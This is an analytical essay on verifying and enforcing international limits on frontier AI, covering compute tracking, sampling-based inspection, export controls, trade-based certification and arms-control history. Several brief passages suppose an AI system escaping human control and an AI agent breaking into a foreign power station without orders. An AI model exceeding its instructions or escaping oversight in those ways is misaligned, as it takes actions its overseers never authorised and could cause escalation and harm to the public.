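A data centre with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide because it is large and uses a lot of electricity. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines how outsiders can follow the construction and operation of such sites from space. Researchers at Epoch AI, which keeps a public database of large data centres, found Amazon and Microsoft sites while searching satellite images for one of Meta's. But the database mostly covers the United States, so it would help China check American declarations more than it would help the United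 States check Chinese ones.

Smaller data centres are harder to find. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000 H100s, may or may not find one with 1,000, and would probably struggle to find one with fewer than 100. A hidden site with 1,000 chips is a serious problem because it could finish a banned training run in a month and might need only about 1.5 megawatts, which many ordinary factories use.

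The main reply is that someone must first get 1,000 chips, and very few companies design or make them. TSMC produces around 90% of the most advanced processors that go into AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce these. Two or three companies dominate the supply of the special memory. This bottleneck is narrower than any in the chemical industry, so inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to the data centre, although they would also need access to Chinese manufacturers such as SMIC.

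This helps less with chips that companies have already sold. Investigators could trace many of them through sales records, and the AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could locate 98.5% of existing chips. Its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, says in an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox that about 99% of the relevant compute is in large data centres that states could declare. Both figures come from the same group, so the second adds little independent support.

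For suspected hidden sites, the annotated draft provides for challenge inspections modelled on the chemical treaty's, but a majority of the agency's 15-member council must approve each one. An accused state could therefore block an inspection by getting eight members to vote against it. It would be better to copy the chemical treaty's rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. But no government has ever requested a challenge inspection under the chemical treaty, so an AI treaty should not rely on them to find most of the cheating.

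### How do you take a sample of a computation?

An AI inspector who opens a server learns very little, because a chip looks the same whether it is training a banned model or answering questions about recipes. The closest match to chemical sampling is a design in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*. In outline, it works as follows:

1. The operator of the data centre declares what its chips are doing, such as serving a particular approved model to customers.
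2. Devices called network taps copy the traffic that passes between the servers.
3. The system calculates a hash of the record, a short code that would change if anyone altered the record later. The inspecting side receives this code, so the operator cannot rewrite the record afterwards.
4. The inspecting side picks parts of the record at random, and separate computers run those parts of the declared work again.
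5. If the results don't match the record, the operator has to explain why.

Random sampling reduces the number of records inspectors must check. If 1% of the records are false, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one false record (1 − 0.99^300). If only 0.1% are false, the chance falls to 26%, and inspectors would need to sample about 3,000 records to reach 95%. A large training run would usually occupy many chips for days, so it should leave many suspicious records.

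But sampling covers only the traffic that passes through the taps. An operator could run an extra cable around them, so inspectors would still have to examine the building.

Rerunning the work is also difficult, because small differences in the order of calculations can change the result slightly even when nobody has cheated. Engineers have shown that they can remove these differences when running a single model, but doing so for every training program in a large data centre would be a huge job, and one software update could undo it. Inspectors could instead accept small mismatches, but that could let some cheating go undetected.

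Two companies or governments would also have to agree on what to check. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* lists claims they could check, including that a data centre is running a model that has passed certain tests, or that training uses agreed code and data. Amodo is building some of the tools for this, but some tools can check only one claim, so it wants companies and governments to decide which claims matter most.

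By August 2026 developers had mostly agreed on the design of a first working version of a verification system, according to Cankaya in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*. Its devices would attach to existing data centres, so governments would not have to wait for new chips. The AI Futures Project thinks suitable technology is one to two years away. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report that makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, finds that states could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort.

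Monitoring built into the chips themselves may take longer. The notes to the annotated draft cite a 2024 estimate by Aarne and colleagues that a version able to withstand a capable state would take two to five years to develop, and report little progress by 2025. Weaker versions might take only months.

These estimates mostly come from people who want verification to succeed, and no one has tested a complete system against a government determined to defeat it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore proposes six layers of checks, so that one can cover another's weaknesses. Some layers use hardware, and others rely on people, including whistleblowers. If three independent checks each miss a violation 30% of the time, all three miss it only 2.7% of the time. In practice the checks would not be fully independent, because a state that controls the building can interfere with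 several of them at once.

If no method works well enough, the annotated draft allows a crude alternative in which inspectors require the operator to switch the chips off and then check that they stay off.

### Protecting the weights during an inspection

Managed access would matter even more for AI than for chemicals, because a rival who obtained a copy of the model weights would have the whole product. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a proposed verification method for the Biological Weapons Convention partly to protect companies' secrets.

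The design with network taps deals with this by keeping the evidence separate from the people who ask for it. The checking computers are in a room with no outside network connection and can send out only a small amount of information, ideally little more than a yes or no. Each side can use equipment it trusts, so neither has to rely on chips made by the other. This is stricter than anything in the chemical treaty, whose inspectors see the plant directly.

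Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually allow the same verification without a sealed room. They prove mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. In principle, an operator could use one to prove that it had run an approved model without showing anyone the weights. The technique is not yet mature enough for this use, and the system's designer treats it as a fallback.

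Inspectors also need to know that they are testing the right model. A developer could show them a weak or well-behaved version and sell a different one to customers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* includes checking the authenticity of model tests among its three goals, alongside locating compute and ruling out large training runs. A hash, which is a short code computed from the model's weights, could help because different weights would produce different codes.

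Military data centres would be the hardest to open to inspectors. The annotated draft allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, as the chemical treaty does through managed access. This might persuade defence ministries to accept inspection, but a government that wanted to cheat would then know where to put a banned project.

### Plan A and the chips that nobody finds

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal in *AI 2040*, would allow more AI progress than MIRI's draft would. *AI 2040* calls the plan "a recommendation, not a prediction". In its scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

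The two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new chips, then locate existing ones and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres that both can audit. Operators would publish the size of their training runs and prove that they are running the code they claim to run. Each country would regulate its own companies while the others check, so the arrangement resembles START more than the OPCW. Kokotajlo estimates that the initial equipment would cost less than $10 billion.

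Companies continue to train better models, but only up to a capability limit that both governments raise together. In the mid-2030s, the companies pause when their models roughly match the most capable humans, and use those models to work on making more powerful ones safe.

*Introducing Plan A* estimates that a secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive lead. In the repeated game described earlier, Plan A makes m very long, which gives other states time to detect the cheating and respond.

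In one branch of the scenario, a covert project still has computing power equal to about 500,000 H100s, out of some 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. On the assumptions used above, that is enough to do 10^24 FLOP in less than an hour and a half, and 10^26 in about six days. Under MIRI's draft, a covert project of this size would be a disastrous failure of verification. Plan A accepts the risk because the legal projects would have hundreds of times as much compute and should stay well ahead.

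Scher and colleagues argue instead that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips as well as their share of the total. Which view is right depends on the threat. A secret system that is years behind rival systems would do little to give a state military superiority, but it could still cause a catastrophe if it escaped human control or helped someone make a pathogen. Plan A argues that by then the leading systems could help defend against such a catastrophe, but this is less certain than its estimate of where the chips are.

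### Copies and scattered chips

Nobody can prove that a state has deleted its last copy of a file, whereas OPCW inspectors can watch it burn its last declared tonne of mustard gas. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many of their weights were available to download. MIRI's annotated draft therefore doesn't require the recall of weights that are already public, but it bans further training of these older models above 10^23 FLOP.

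That would prevent large improvements, but removing a model's safeguards usually takes far less compute. A cluster below the monitoring limit could also run some very large models. Sixteen H100s have about 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, and a model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each needs 1,000 gigabytes. Inspection could limit how many copies a group runs, since each copy needs chips, but it could not stop a small group from running a single copy.

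For future models, Plan A would keep the weights inside secure data centres. Guards would search people for storage devices, and the network connection would be so slow that copying the weights out would take decades. For a 1,000-gigabyte file, the limit would be about 1.6 kilobytes a second, or less than a page of text each second. A research site might manage with that, but a data centre serving thousands of customers could not, so it would need other protections. Plan A would also stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030.

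A developer would find it hard to avoid inspectors by spreading a training run over many small sites, because training requires moving a great deal of data, which travels much more slowly between buildings than between chips in the same room. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander notes that the largest such run so far was about 0.1% of frontier scale, and cites an estimate that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5–10% of all the world's phones and computers, which no government could arrange secretly.

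This answer works well for Plan A, which focuses mainly on the frontier, but less well for MIRI's draft. If a frontier run takes 10^27 FLOP, 0.1% of that is 10^24, the level above which the draft bans training. A state could divide 1,000 chips among 63 sites of no more than 16 each. The draft forbids linking small clusters for a banned run, but inspectors would have to notice the links, and the sites might look like ordinary offices. Slow connections between sites would stretch the run well beyond 29 days, perhaps to many months, giving investigators more time to find it.

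### What can inspectors do about AI that already exists?

Chemical plants use similar equipment to make ordinary products and weapons ingredients, but inspectors can usually tell the two apart by testing a sample. An AI model that helps nurses check doses can also help a poisoner choose a dose, and inspectors could tell these uses apart only by reading what users write. Checking the size of training runs avoids the need to read users' messages, because a run above the limit breaks the rule whatever the developer intended.

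It is also easier to check whether somebody is training a model than how they use one. With 2025 algorithms, training needed much faster connections between chips than inference (running a finished model) did. Inspectors could therefore let a data centre run existing models but fit slow cables that make large-scale training impractical. This distinction is becoming less reliable because developers now train models partly by having them attempt huge numbers of tasks and rewarding the successful attempts. Most of the computing in that process is inference.

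AI agents already in use are the largest gap. An agent can break into a computer network or help design a weapon without a new training run, so its owner could still be complying with every FLOP threshold. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, which is one reason they want development to stop before anyone trains such systems. They argue that once running a model can cause a catastrophe, a treaty has to control inference as well, which would require more intrusive inspection.

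That point may be close. According to the notes to the annotated draft, existing models in August 2025 did not obviously seem able to do much to advance the creation of superintelligence. Alexander writes that by mid-2026 the US government had temporarily banned Anthropic's Claude Fable over concerns about hacking and terrorism, then allowed it back after Anthropic promised more safeguards. He expected open-weight models to match its abilities within 6 to 12 months.

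Data-centre inspections could still help with agents, because running millions of them takes many chips. Inspectors could use network taps and random checks to confirm that a data centre runs only approved models, with their safeguards in place. This would suit a treaty that required developers to test models before release. The checks would not cover small private clusters or catch users who tricked an approved model into doing harm. AI companies already look for users who seek help with biological weapons, but international inspectors would need some access to customers' conversations to verify this monitoring. Inspections under the chemical treaty raise no comparable privacy problem, because inspectors can test a solvent without access to private communications.

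## Could access to markets and chips bring states and companies under common AI rules?

Access to trade might give states a reason to join an AI agreement, whereas inspectors can only check whether states are keeping it. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that countries with common AI safety rules trade AI products and chips with one another, and refuse that trade to countries without such rules. This would put the most pressure on states that depend on foreign chips and customers, and the least on those that have both at home.

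### How jurisdictional certification would work

The proposal covers civilian AI, which means everything except systems that a state builds for its military, its spies or similar purposes. It would work as follows:

1. States that already regulate AI agree on minimum standards and set up an International AI Organization (IAIO).
2. Each member writes the standards into its own law. In one version, developers need a licence for any model above a threshold such as 10^24 FLOP. The firms that train such models need one too, as do data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.
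3. A national regulator issues the licences and monitors the firms.
4. The IAIO audits the regulator. If the country has the right laws and can enforce them, the IAIO certifies the whole jurisdiction.
5. Members refuse to import AI products from uncertified jurisdictions, or other goods whose supply chains use AI from there.
6. Members can also refuse to export chips and models to those jurisdictions.

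Suppose a Canadian company wants to train a large model. It sends its plans to the Canadian regulator, and the IAIO checks the regulator. The IAIO's staff don't need to see the company's algorithms, so a rival government can't obtain the company's secrets through them. Trager and colleagues admit that this is only a partial solution, because nobody can set a sensible FLOP threshold without knowing how efficient the best algorithms have become.

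Auditing a regulator is also a weaker check than inspecting a company directly. OPCW inspectors walk through the plant, while someone auditing a regulator mostly sees laws, budgets and files. A government that wanted its own developer to win could pass the audit and then enforce the rules loosely against that developer.

A member that punishes an outsider loses money and goodwill, so each would rather leave it to the others. Under a stricter version of the plan, a member must restrict trade with uncertified countries to keep its own certificate, which makes punishment the default. Trager and colleagues concede this version would be harder to launch and might fall apart if one of the largest markets left.

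### Evidence from planes, ships and bank transfers

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well states supervise their airlines and publishes the results. It cannot ground planes, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also checks countries against ICAO standards and can restrict the airlines of countries that fail. In January 2014 the FAA downgraded India for having too few trained inspectors, which stopped Indian airlines from adding flights to the United States. India's cabinet had approved 75 more inspectors less than two weeks earlier. The FAA restored India's rating in April 2015.

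Trager and colleagues also note that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when ICAO was founded, to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers rose many thousandfold. This is weaker evidence than the Indian case because planes and navigation also improved greatly.

The International Maritime Organization sets standards for shipping and audits states, while port authorities detain or turn away substandard ships. In 2006, European auditors first found faults in how the Philippines trained ships' officers. The faults persisted until the European Commission threatened to stop recognising Philippine certificates, which about 50,000 officers on European ships relied on. The Philippines then reformed its training system, and in March 2023 the Commission decided to keep recognising the certificates.

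The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 created in 1989, sets rules against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. It puts countries with weak controls on a grey list if they are working to fix them, and on a black list if they are not. South Africa rushed a law through in December 2022 to try to avoid the grey list. The FATF listed it anyway in February 2023, and removed it in October 2025 after South Africa completed 22 agreed tasks.

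South Africa is one case, but Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, finds a wider pattern of listed countries changing their laws. She argues that banks and investors treat the list as a warning and pull back, so governments reform to win them back. Estimates of the pullback vary widely. *Do Warnings Change Behavior* puts the fall in banking and capital inflows at 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP, while White & Case's *The Economic Impact of FATF Grey-Listing* reports an estimate of 7.6% of GDP for capital inflows. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020), in *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do*, re-ran models that had seemed to confirm the market explanation and call the evidence mixed.

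If governments reform mainly because of pressure from investors, an AI list needs markets that react to it. But if they reform mainly because a public listing embarrasses them, a list might change their conduct without any trade ban.

The share of countries complying with the FATF's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, according to Trager and colleagues. That figure mostly measures whether countries have passed the required laws, and nobody knows how much money laundering those laws prevented. The FATF has also been more lenient with powerful countries. In 2016 it gave the United States its lowest rating for transparency about who owns companies, but never put the country on either of its lists.

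### Why every country joined the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best example of trade limits bringing outsiders into a safety agreement. Its parties agreed to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Without the trade limits, a country that stayed out could have benefited from the phase-out while its factories took over the CFC business.

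The Montreal Protocol removed most of the advantage of staying outside the treaty. Members could not import CFCs from non-members from 1990, or export CFCs to them from 1993. They also stopped importing refrigerators and air conditioners that contained CFCs from non-members. South Korea had been expanding its CFC production, but it also wanted to sell appliances and cars abroad, and it joined in 1992. By 2009 every UN member had joined. The chemical weapons treaty has much narrower trade limits, which have not brought in Egypt, Israel or North Korea.

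The trade limits were only one cause of this. Chemical companies were developing substitutes, and poorer countries got ten extra years to comply. China and India refused to join until richer countries promised in 1990 to pay the extra costs of switching. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

The parties also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs, and decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. The IAIO plan's rule on supply chains has the same problem. A customs officer can test a refrigerator for CFCs but cannot tell whether an engineer designed it with an uncertified model. Trager and colleagues point to chain-of-custody records, which forestry certifiers use to follow timber from the forest to the shop, and to methods for marking digital files. These work when suppliers are honest, but a supplier could leave out that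 it used the model.

### When would joining pay?

Suppose a state would gain $12 billion a year by staying outside an AI agreement, because its developers would save money and release products sooner. It earns $20 billion a year from foreign AI customers, and foreign chips are worth another $10 billion a year to it. It should join if staying out would cost it more than $12 billion a year.

| | Customers lost | Chips lost | Yearly loss | Best choice |
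|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small club | 25% | 20% | $5bn + $2bn = $7bn | Stay out |
| Large club | 70% | 80% | $14bn + $8bn = $22bn | Join |
| Large club, but half the customers still buy and smugglers or local factories replace most of the chips | 35% | 30% | $7bn + $3bn = $10bn | Stay out |

The club has to be large enough. If its members accounted for the same share of both markets, the break-even point would be 40% (12 ÷ 30). Outsiders lose more by staying out each time a new member joins, so the first members are the hardest to recruit and the last outsiders face the most pressure.

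The club must also be able to control the goods, as the last row shows, and its threat must be credible. A state facing the large club should join only if it thinks the chance of enforcement is above about 55% (12 ÷ 22). It has some reason to doubt enforcement, because chipmakers inside the club would also lose sales and would lobby for exceptions.

Trade pressure also has an upper limit, which is $30 billion a year in this example. If a government valued staying out of the rules at $100 billion a year because it expected a permanent lead in AI, it would accept losing every foreign chip and customer.

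### Chips are easier to withhold than models

So few companies make advanced AI chips that a small number of governments could withhold most of the supply. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, wants them to use this power to stop superintelligence. In *Persuasion*, he proposes that countries banning it use export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation against any outsider that tries to build it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites Belfield's related proposal for a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

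Withholding chips also gives the outsider a reason to make its own. China is already making its own chips, so each year of controls probably makes the threat of withholding them a little weaker. A club that wanted to use chips as leverage over China would do better to offer access early than to wait until China no longer needed it.

Members could also control models that a company runs on its own servers. Alexander notes in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that when the United States tells foreign companies to block American users, they comply. Skilled users can get around these blocks, but a large bank would be unlikely to try.

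This kind of pressure is mostly ineffective against open-weight models. If a developer in an uncertified country publishes its weights, a firm in a member country can download them for free, so customs has no sale to stop. The member country could ban its companies from using the model, but the developer would lose little revenue because it was giving the model away. The developer would feel more pressure if it also sold a hosted version or needed foreign chips for its next model.

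### Export controls in 2025 and 2026

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025 and in place for four months, resembled the export half of the plan. Destinations that accepted safety and security conditions could get the most advanced American models and large clusters of chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Certain allies and small orders were exempt. Nvidia called the rules "unprecedented and misguided", according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025).

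The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before enforcement began. The formal repeal in November 2026 also removed a control on the weights of the most advanced models, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) still presents the rule as a sign that Washington was willing to make market access depend on verifiable compliance. But a foreign government would be unwise to rebuild its regulators in return for an offer that the next president can cancel. A treaty would make the offer more durable, although countries can also withdraw from treaties.

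Washington's chip policy towards China has a different purpose. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the normal refusal of applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China with case-by-case review. An exporter must show that the sale won't delay American orders, and can ship to China at most half as many of a given chip as it has shipped to American customers. An American laboratory must test samples, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

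The Bureau, part of the Commerce Department, says these conditions protect American technological superiority. None of them requires China to regulate AI safety, so China can't get more chips by regulating it. The IAIO plan depends on offering access in exchange for such regulation.

In September 2025 the United States extended its export controls to companies at least half-owned by firms on its blacklists. China responded in October with broad new limits on rare earths, and the two governments then suspended both measures for a year. The American suspension was set to run until 9 November 2026 unless extended (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The two governments cooperated to lift threats against each other, but they agreed nothing about how to build AI safely.

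On 12 June 2026, the United States used an export control to order Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, including Americans. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order gave no details and that officials had described only a narrow way around Fable's safeguards. The company agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports that the Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, after two weeks of work with the company.

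This episode is good evidence that a government can cut off a hosted model within hours. The order also cut off customers in allied countries, whatever safety rules those countries had.

In November 2026 the United States moved to restrict Chinese companies' access to chips they rent abroad. Under the new rule, exporters need a licence to supply any data centre that rents more than a set amount of compute to companies from China and certain other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the limit as about 750 H100s. On the assumptions used earlier, that many chips could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 39 days. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) describes Megaspeed, a company founded in Singapore that rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese firms and is suspected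 by the United States of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

The rule also covers chips already installed in a data centre if the centre later starts renting them to such companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau used to advise that export rules did not cover renting computing power, and had lobbied for a law to change that.

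Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need licences for advanced chips, and the Commerce Department says it could restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia's trade minister announced the same month that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Malaysia seems to be responding as Trager and colleagues hope smaller states will, by tightening its oversight to keep its access to chips. So far, export controls have deepened the rivalry with China while probably improving supervision in some third countries. A future agreement could reuse the customer checks and disclosures, but China would have to believe their purpose had changed.

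### Would such trade limits be lawful?

The WTO has already judged a scheme that certified countries. From 1989 American law banned imports of shrimp from countries that the United States had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the aim but ruled that the United States had discriminated unfairly. The United States had required other countries to adopt essentially its own rules, and had given Caribbean countries more time and help than Asian ones. It had also refused shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets if they came from uncertified countries. The United States then began accepting programmes that worked about as well as its own and opened talks with the Asian countries. Malaysia challenged it again but lost in 2001.

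An AI scheme could meet most of these requirements by accepting different laws that achieve the same results and inviting every country to join on equal terms. The last fault is harder to fix because the plan certifies jurisdictions instead of firms. A careful developer in an uncertified country could complain that members refused its model without examining it. To be lawful, the scheme might need to let such a developer submit its model for testing.

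Trager and colleagues argue that their trade limits are compatible with WTO rules on their face. The rules allow measures necessary to protect life or health, and a separate exception covers certain security measures. To decide whether a measure is necessary, WTO judges consider how important its aim is, how much it contributes to that aim, how far it restricts trade, and whether a milder alternative is reasonably available. Preventing an AI disaster would easily count as important. It would be harder to show that no milder alternative is available, since China could argue that the United States should test Chinese models instead of banning them all.

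Limits on chip exports need an exception too, because WTO rules generally forbid export bans. China lost a case on this point in 2014 over its limits on rare earth exports. Members could also ask for a waiver. They did so in 2003 for a scheme that allows trade in rough diamonds only between participating countries, to keep out diamonds that finance wars. But the WTO normally grants waivers by consensus, so a large country outside an AI agreement could block one.

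### Would certification favour rich states and large firms?

A fixed cost burdens small developers most. At an illustrative rent of $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $1.4 million, which many start-ups and some universities can afford. If a licence cost $1 million in staff and testing, it would add about 70% to that bill, but only 0.1% to a training run costing $1 billion. A higher threshold would spare small developers but let more capable models go unlicensed.

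Poorer countries have a similar complaint. They would have to build a regulator for an industry they may not have, under standards that richer states wrote. The FATF's grey list has had side effects of this kind. Countries on it received up to 10% fewer cross-border payments, which can hurt families and charities that did nothing wrong.

Existing AI laws also differ in form. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that some, including those of Peru, France and Singapore, ban certain activities outright, while others permit activities under conditions. A standard written for one kind of law would fit badly into the other. The IAIO could avoid some of this trouble by judging results, as the FATF partly does.

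Trager and colleagues propose that the IAIO monitor firms directly for any state that asks, so that a small country would not need its own testing laboratory. They also propose technical help of the kind that ICAO arranged for Kyrgyzstan after an audit in 2016, when experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there. A country's certificates would be more useful if other countries accepted them without repeating the work. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) treats membership of existing networks for mutual recognition of certification systems as one sign that a country is ready for this.

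Help for poorer countries would need funding. The obvious model is the Montreal Protocol's fund, which covers the extra costs of complying and helped to bring in China and India. *The Open-Weight Paradox* suggests using development banks, bilateral agreements or a dedicated fund to pay for chips with built-in controls. Poorer countries would use these chips first in public services such as health, farming advice and schools.

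Plan A would give middle powers a share of the world's compute as a condition of joining. It would also require companies to publish the research behind their models, so that others with enough chips could build comparable ones. Plan A forecasts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries will each have at least a quarter as much compute as the leading laboratory. But Alexander fears that a government could adopt the parts of the plan that concentrate power, such as the ban on new open-weight models, without the parts that spread it.

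Shared compute could also leave its recipients dependent. Plan A's chips would eventually contain software that lets either the United States or China stop them from running. A hospital system in Kenya that relied on such chips could lose the use of them in a dispute that had nothing to do with Kenya, much as Anthropic's foreign customers lost Fable overnight. Governments could reduce this risk by agreeing that nobody may switch off shared chips unless the country using them has been found to have broken the rules. The agreement could allow an exception in emergencies, but only for a few days.

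## Would the leading AI powers accept such limits?

Trade pressure from other countries would have little effect on the United States and China, so an agreement to limit advanced AI depends on whether those two governments want it. Both joined the chemical weapons ban, but their reasons for accepting it only partly apply to AI.

### Why states gave up chemical weapons

Poison gas was a disappointing weapon. In the First World War it killed about 90,000 soldiers, roughly 1% of the military dead, and injured perhaps a million more without deciding the war. Armies issued gas masks, and the wind could blow the gas back over the troops who had released it. By the 1980s, the superpowers had substitutes for the chemical weapons they were giving up. A modern army could do most of what gas did with ordinary explosives, and nuclear weapons could deter a chemical attack.

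People also hated gas more than many deadlier weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned its use in war but still allowed states to stockpile it. Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that the ban would lapse if any country broke it. In March 1988 Iraqi forces gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja and killed up to 5,000 people, which made a complete ban more urgent.

Even so, the treaty took 24 years to negotiate. Governments put chemical weapons on the agenda of the Geneva disarmament talks in 1968 and finished the text in 1992. For much of that time they disagreed about inspections. In 1984 the United States proposed inspections at any place and any time, perhaps expecting the Soviet Union to refuse. When Mikhail Gorbachev's government accepted challenge inspections in 1987, American and British officials began to worry about their own secrets, which led to managed access.

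The United States was still making chemical weapons during these talks, having resumed production in December 1987 after an 18-year break. It stopped in 1990, the year George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed their disarmament agreement. The Cold War was ending, and the American and Soviet armies no longer expected to fight each other in Germany. The agreement showed other governments that the two largest owners were willing to disarm. In May 1991 Bush also promised to give up the right to retaliate with chemical weapons once the worldwide treaty came into force.

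Chemical companies supported the treaty too. The American industry's trade association advised the negotiators and later lobbied the Senate, and some of its members hosted practice inspections. The association had a commercial motive. The treaty restricts trade with countries that haven't joined, and the association estimated that staying out could cost American firms up to $600 million a year in exports. Companies made hardly any money from nerve agents, so the ban burdened them with little more than paperwork and inspections. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have also asked governments for rules, but a limit on frontier AI would restrict the main product their companies sell.

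The treaty still struggled to win the two-thirds majority it needed in the Senate. Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, argued that the most dangerous countries would stay out or cheat. The Clinton administration had a vote postponed in September 1996 because it expected to lose. On 24 April 1997, five days before the treaty took effect, the Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26. Senators attached 28 conditions, one of which bars inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad. A law passed the next year lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. The United States insisted on these exceptions for weapons it had already decided to destroy, so it would probably want wider ones for AI.

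### A test of which weapons states will limit

Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, studied past attempts at arms control and concluded that success depends on desirability and feasibility. Desirability depends on how a weapon's military value compares with its "horribleness", which includes cruelty, harm to civilians and any threat to political order. Medieval popes, for example, banned the crossbow, which threatened the power of rulers. Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether states can comply with it, whether they can check on one another, and how many must take part.

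Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical ones, but the states that own them have refused to give them up because they are so useful. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that arms control works best for weapons that are not especially valuable. They also think a treaty's legal status matters little, because states mostly comply out of fear that others will respond in kind. They cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

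Applied to this case, their questions give roughly the following answers:

| Question | Chemical weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| How great is the military value? | Limited | Uncertain, possibly decisive |
| How horrible does it seem? | Very, after repeated massacres | Opinions differ, and the worst harms are still predictions |
| Can states write a clear rule? | Yes, a ban on all use as a weapon | A ban on "AI" would be hopeless, but a compute limit is fairly clear |
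| Could a state break the rule by accident? | Rarely | Yes, if its AI agents exceed their instructions |
| Can others check? | Yes at declared plants, with difficulty elsewhere | Probably at large data centres, with difficulty elsewhere |
| How many states have to join? | Nearly all | Two at first for frontier training, many more later |

Accidents can end restraint that both sides want. In August 1940, German bombers lost their way and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, Hitler then began the Blitz, and the restraint both sides had shown towards cities collapsed. An AI agent that broke into a foreign power station without orders could cause similar escalation.

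Lamberth and Scharre see the number of states as a bigger obstacle than the table indicates, because they regard AI as a widespread technology like electricity. They are right about most military uses of AI, but frontier training is different because only American and Chinese developers are near the frontier. The military value of frontier training is a bigger obstacle to limits than the number of states involved.

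### Have great powers given up a weapon they could not replace?

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. If they are right, the chemical treaty says little about whether the United States and China would limit AI. Several other agreements look like possible counterexamples:

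| Agreement | What it restricted | What states could use instead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | The number and size of battleships | Cruisers and submarines | Lapsed in 1936, after Japan gave notice |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | All biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | In force, but the Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Defences against long-range missiles | The threat of nuclear retaliation | The United States left in 2002 |
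| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | Missiles launched from ships and aircraft | The United States left in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating |
| Protocol on blinding lasers, 1995 | Lasers designed to blind people | Ordinary weapons | In force and largely kept |

The naval treaty is the best counterexample. In 1922 the battleship was the most powerful weapon a state could own, and cruisers were a poor replacement. The United States, Britain and Japan nevertheless cancelled ships they were already building. But they kept the rest of their battleships, and the treaty's ratio gave Japan only three for every five held by each of the others. Japanese naval officers resented this, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty.

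Nuclear arms control followed a similar pattern. The United States and Russia have cut their combined stockpiles from more than 60,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to around 10,000, but each has kept enough to destroy the other. When a 1972 agreement froze the number of missile launchers, both sides put more warheads on each missile.

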